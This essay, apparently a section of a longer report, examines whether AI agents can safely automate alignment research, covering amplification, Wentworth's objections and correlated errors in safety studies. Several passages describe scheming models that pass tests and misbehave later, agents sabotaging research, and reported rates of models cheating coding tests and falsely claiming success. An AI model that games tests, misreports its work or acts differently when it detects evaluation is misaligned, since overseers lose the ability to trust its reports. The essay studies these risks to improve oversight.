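In a 2023 podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike, who was then at OpenAI, said he expected AI to take over one type of task after another and wanted it to eventually do 99% or 99.9% of them. If people do the remaining 1%, there are 100 hours' worth of research for each hour they work. Even if they spent all their time checking, they would have 36 seconds for each hour of research. The plan's success would therefore make verification a bottleneck.

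Some of this has already happened at Anthropic, where Leike moved. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike reports that Claude was writing almost all the research code, doing most of the transcript reading and searching for misaligned behaviour automatically. He expects the rest of the transition to be gradual, so that safeguards can improve along with the models.

### Amplification and the tree of consultations

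Alignment researchers were studying ways to split up hard questions before agents could do research. In iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of an AI model. This team is slow, so developers train a new model to imitate its answers. The person then works with copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats.

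Suppose the first model can add only two numbers. To add four, the person gives one pair to each of two copies of the model and adds the results. The next model learns to add four numbers in one step, and the one after that learns to add eight. After ten rounds, the model can add 2,048 numbers.

Researchers call the training step "distillation", which is different from distillation loss, the information missing from a summary. Imitation can also preserve errors. If the team forgets to carry a digit and the person does not notice, the next model learns to make the same mistake.

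HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH") is an idealized version of amplification with no limit on its size. A person has a short time to answer a question but can put smaller questions to copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. With two smaller questions at each step, 100 rounds of amplification would approximate a tree of about 10^30 copies.

The research organization Ought tested whether people could solve problems by each doing a small piece of the work. It gave groups puzzles from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems. Each person worked for five or ten minutes (accounts differ) and passed their notes to the next. According to a participant's account, relayed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, people spent most of their time catching up on the notes and kept repeating each other's work. Eventually one person, usually the same one, would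 ignore the notes and solve the whole problem alone.

The test was hard to pass because the participants had so little time. Before anyone tried it, another researcher predicted that ten minutes would be too short to explain a hard puzzle to the next person, and later suggested that thirty might have been enough. The participants also had no time to work out a good procedure together. The result is good evidence that a task can be too small to be worth handing over, but we can't infer much from it about agents that can work on one lemma for hours.

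### Wentworth's objection

In 2022 Wentworth argued that the time limit was only part of the trouble, because hard problems rarely split into parts that people can solve separately. Companies struggle to split them well despite strong financial reasons to do so. For example, a business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but one person who knew both would usually write a better contract. Similarly, in engineering, the easiest way to fix a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm, but nobody will notice this if separate groups work on the laser and the algorithm.

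Wentworth also expects persuasive wrong answers to travel up the tree. Someone far down might ignore the question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is convincing, each person above passes it on. This process selects answers for persuasiveness, even if everyone is honest.

Suppose that 1,000 agents each report a finding, and that each finding has an independent 1% chance of being wrong but more exciting than any correct one. Each parent agent passes up the most exciting of the ten findings it receives, so after three levels a single finding reaches the top. It is correct only if all 1,000 findings are correct, which has a probability of 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Even if a check at the bottom removed 99% of the wrong findings, the top finding would still be wrong about 10% of the time. Real parent agents do not choose by excitement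 alone, but a lead agent that asks only for the most important results is selecting findings in a similar way.

Other alignment researchers replied that human organizations are a poor guide. They argued that copies of one model have no careers or departments to protect, that developers can work out a good procedure once and give it to every copy, and that the tree of agents could be vastly larger than any human organization. Wentworth accepted the point about procedures but thought somebody should test it. In response to the other two points, Wentworth said that most bureaucrats are trying to help, that startups of 20 people with a common goal still have trouble coordinating, and that organizations tend to get worse as they grow.

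The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem by agents (Section 6) has since weakened the claim about splitting, although the team of 1,000 started with milestones that an earlier team had found. It does less to weaken the claim about persuasion, because the agents could use only lemmas that Lean had checked, and a persuasive argument can't get a false lemma through that check. Wentworth would also be more hopeful about a tree whose members could run experiments. Alignment researchers can run experiments, but they have nothing like Lean to check their interpretations of the results.

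### Errors without any intent to deceive

Bowkis and colleagues worry that a team of agents could work honestly and still produce a convincing assessment that is wrong, much as honest group theorists announced a complete classification of the finite simple groups while the quasithin case was unfinished. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. A scheming agent might sabotage the research, or the agents might find no way to make the next system safe, in which case people would at least know it.

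The case against handing alignment research to agents rests on how hard the work is to judge. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, while fuzzy tasks lack them. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The danger lies in tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Alignment research has many of these, because nobody can safely give a powerful system the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does. Researchers instead measure substitutes, such as honesty test results or the behaviour of a weaker model, and then have to judge how much these reveal about the real system.

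The next step in the argument is that flawed judgement produces errors nobody detects, even when the agent hides nothing. If an agent learns from human approval, it learns whatever mistakes people approve of. The same people, or others with similar training, then review its work and approve of those mistakes again.

Most sciences recover from such errors. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment research cannot rely on this process, because the deployed system itself might be what reveals that an assessment was wrong.

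*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, attributes the difference in difficulty to a trade-off between safe and direct feedback. A company that wants an AI system to make money can let it trade with virtual money and then with real money. Trading with real money is a more direct test and more expensive, but the company survives a bad result and learns from it. The most direct test of whether a superhuman system is aligned is to deploy it, and safer tests may not measure alignment.

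For very capable systems, this is the strongest part of the argument. It is weaker for the early steps, where a mistake may be serious but not irreversible. If progress is as gradual as Leike expects, people could learn from the failures of Agent 1 before they depend on Agent 10. But those lessons would have to apply to a system that can do things its predecessors could not.

### Five studies and one assumption

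An assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each providing evidence that the next system is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, the combined evidence is much weaker than it looks.

A smaller example shows how much weaker the evidence is when studies share an assumption. Suppose people initially put the chance that a new system is scheming at 20%. Agents then run five studies, all of which assume that the system cannot tell a test from real use. There is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, in which case a scheming system will behave well in every study. If the assumption is true, each study independently has a 10% chance of missing a scheming system. For simplicity, suppose no study flags a safe system as scheming.

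The chance that any one study misses a scheming system is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

All five studies find nothing. Someone who treats them as independent will calculate that a scheming system would pass them all with probability 0.19^5, or about 0.00025. The risk then seems to be

(0.2 × 0.00025) / (0.2 × 0.00025 + 0.8) ≈ 0.006%

But all five miss together whenever the assumption is false, so the true probability of passing is just over 0.1 (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1^5). That makes the risk 2.4%, about 400 times as high.

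| Studies that found nothing | Risk if counted as independent | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 0.006% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 0.0000015% | 2.4% |

After the second study, more studies of the same kind hardly reduce the risk. A good test of the assumption would help much more. If it lowered the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the risk would fall to 0.25%.

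Correlation between errors makes a safety assessment less reliable, because the assessment fails only if every study misses the danger, but it makes a proof more reliable, because a theorem needs all its lemmas to be right (Section 1). An agent team that is well organized for mathematics may therefore be badly organized for safety assessment.

Some critics think the paper overstates the danger of overconfidence. They argue that people know agents' work is unreliable and will discount it, so the main harm will be a huge volume of research that changes nobody's mind very much. The example suggests that discounting only partly prevents overconfidence. If cautious readers assume that each study misses scheming 60% of the time instead of 19%, they will put the risk at 1.9% after five studies, which is close to the truth, but at 0.15% after ten, which is far too low. If a team keeps producing studies,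 it will eventually overcome any fixed discount unless readers also ask what the studies have in common.

### Would agents do worse than people?

Human researchers also share assumptions and misjudge evidence. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect agents' errors to be harder to find.

One concern is that training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Suppose a researcher's drafts contain 90 errors that reviewers would catch and 10 that they would miss. Training reduces the 90 to 9 and does not affect the 10. The share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 90% to 47%, but the same 10 get through. This makes review less informative without necessarily making the reviewed work worse. The work gets worse if training also teaches agents to make their errors harder for reviewers to notice, as happens with reviewer-pleasing bias (Section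 9).

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Copies of one model are likely to make similar mistakes, for the reasons in Section 9, and a larger body of research can contain more hidden connections. When agents start to design the measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect every later study that uses it. The solutions for very capable systems may also rest on arguments that no human can follow.

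These arguments are about what is likely, and the paper's measurements support only a small part of them. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples, according to their developers' own documents. So in spring 2026 people could not trust an agent's report without checking it. But a faked test result is among the easiest errors to catch, as Bowkis and colleagues partly concede, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's study. The paper does not measure how often agents misjudge what an experiment implies, how often reviewers miss those mistakes, or how people compare with agents.

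### Research that experiments can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith is more hopeful, mainly because he thinks people can evaluate much of the work. He sorts research by how it can be checked. In some work, success means raising a number, such as a benchmark score. In what he calls normal science, experiments and mathematics constrain the answer. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future, people can do little except think and argue, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

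Carlsmith considers a lot of alignment research normal science. It has advantages over biology, because researchers can look inside a model, change it and repeat an experiment at the speed of a computer. He proposes to automate this empirical work first and use it to improve the methods for checking the conceptual work.

Developers could compare methods of checking a model's answers by keeping recent results in string theory out of its training data. Physicists who don't know string theory would then try to reach those results with the model's help, using different checking methods. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which methods help people find the mistakes they had missed. To learn whether an agent is reliable on problems too hard for people to judge, they could train it on easy problems and test it on slightly harder ones that people can still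 judge. This last method works only if scheming can be ruled out, because a scheming agent could behave well on the tests and badly later.

Carlsmith's reply answers the worry about individual findings well. It also sets a lower target than the paper's most alarming passages do, because he wants agents that match the best human researchers, whose arguments other people can follow. But he grants that combining varied evidence into an accurate estimate of risk is at least partly conceptual work, so his reply leaves the problem of the five studies mostly unresolved.

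Empirical work is also less clear-cut than it looks. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an agent testing a model for dangerous behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to read an ambiguous transcript. Defenders of automation answer that most of these choices make little difference, and that people who review the important results can notice a recurring mistake and change the agents' instructions. That seems right for a choice that affects one study, but it is less reassuring when hundreds of agents make the same choice, because their results then agree and reviewers see no sign of a mistake.

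### When nobody has written the assumption down

Other critics say the danger lies in how researchers frame the question. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks priced bundles of mortgages with a mathematically sound formula, but they estimated the correlations from years when house prices had only risen. Combining the banks' models more carefully would not have helped, because none of them allowed for a general fall in prices. In the 1980s and 1990s, aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots worked exactly as specified. Engineers had been asking whether the automation met its specification, and researchers from another field, the study of human error, had to point out that pilots could lose track of what the autopilot was doing.

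A team of agents could similarly improve its scores for years without asking whether the tests address the right danger. Bowkis and colleagues partly allow for this by listing the choice of research directions among the tasks that are hard to supervise, and shared concepts among the sources of correlation. But the calculation with five studies was possible only because somebody had written the assumption down and given it a 10% chance of being false. Leaving out an assumption that nobody has noticed amounts to giving it no chance of being false. People from other fields, or agents instructed to attack the question itself, are more likely than another reviewer of the same studies to notice such an assumption.

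Engineers who test physical systems, such as self-driving cars, have a partial answer. They list the situations that matter, measure how many of them the tests cover, and extend the list when they discover a new kind of failure. Doing the same for AI systems would let people check part of what is now a fuzzy judgement. It would not show that the tests are relevant to alignment, and the method could fail if a system behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

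### Possible remedies and how to test them

Bowkis and colleagues want agents that do fuzzy tasks well the first time, and they discuss two ways of training them. They do not conclude that people should stop using agents.

Developers could train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might also become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent learns to predict the results of bad tests. Nobody can measure how well it designs new tests, either, without already being able to tell good tests from bad ones.

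The alternative is scalable oversight, using AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. In one version, called debate, two agents argue about a claim, and a person has to settle only the step they disagree on. This works best for deductive arguments, where one false step refutes the whole argument. None of the five studies contains a false step, but a debater could still usefully point out the assumption the studies share. The person would then have to estimate how likely that assumption is to be false and how much each study depends on it.

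Safety engineers have proposed recording such connections in a network of probabilities, which is in effect a dependency graph for evidence. This is probably the closest equivalent to the graph that kept the Fermat agents organized, but it is harder to build because the assumptions behind a study aren't spelled out as they are in a Lean proof. Listing the connections between pairs of studies may also not be enough. Suppose three studies each have an even chance of being wrong, and the third is wrong exactly when the other two are both right or both wrong. Any two of them look independent, but all three are wrong a quarter of the time instead of an eighth.

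People could avoid much of this by basing the assessment on a few important studies. If an agent chooses the studies, however, people have to trust its judgement about which ones are important, and a lead agent that leaves out the one worrying result causes a serious distillation loss.

Several of the paper's proposed studies would replace its arguments with measurements. Researchers could give agents the notes and code from a finished project too recent to be in their training data, and compare how they continue it with what the human team did. They could ask agents to forecast groups of related events, to test directly whether they combine correlated evidence correctly. They could also have one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, helped by agents, try to find them. The planted errors in Section 8 were mostly false numbers and notices, so a collection in which every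 paper is sound and only the shared assumption is wrong would be a harder and more relevant test.

An agent could also periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to read. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from these studies alone, and the accuracy of its predictions would determine the first agent's score. This would penalize distillation loss, because a missing fact makes some conclusions harder to predict. It would not penalize an error that the original studies share. If they all wrongly conclude that a system is safe, a condensed version that leads the second agent to the same conclusion would get a perfect score. Human readers would have to catch such errors, and they are more likely to notice a doubtful assumption in a few studies than in thousands.
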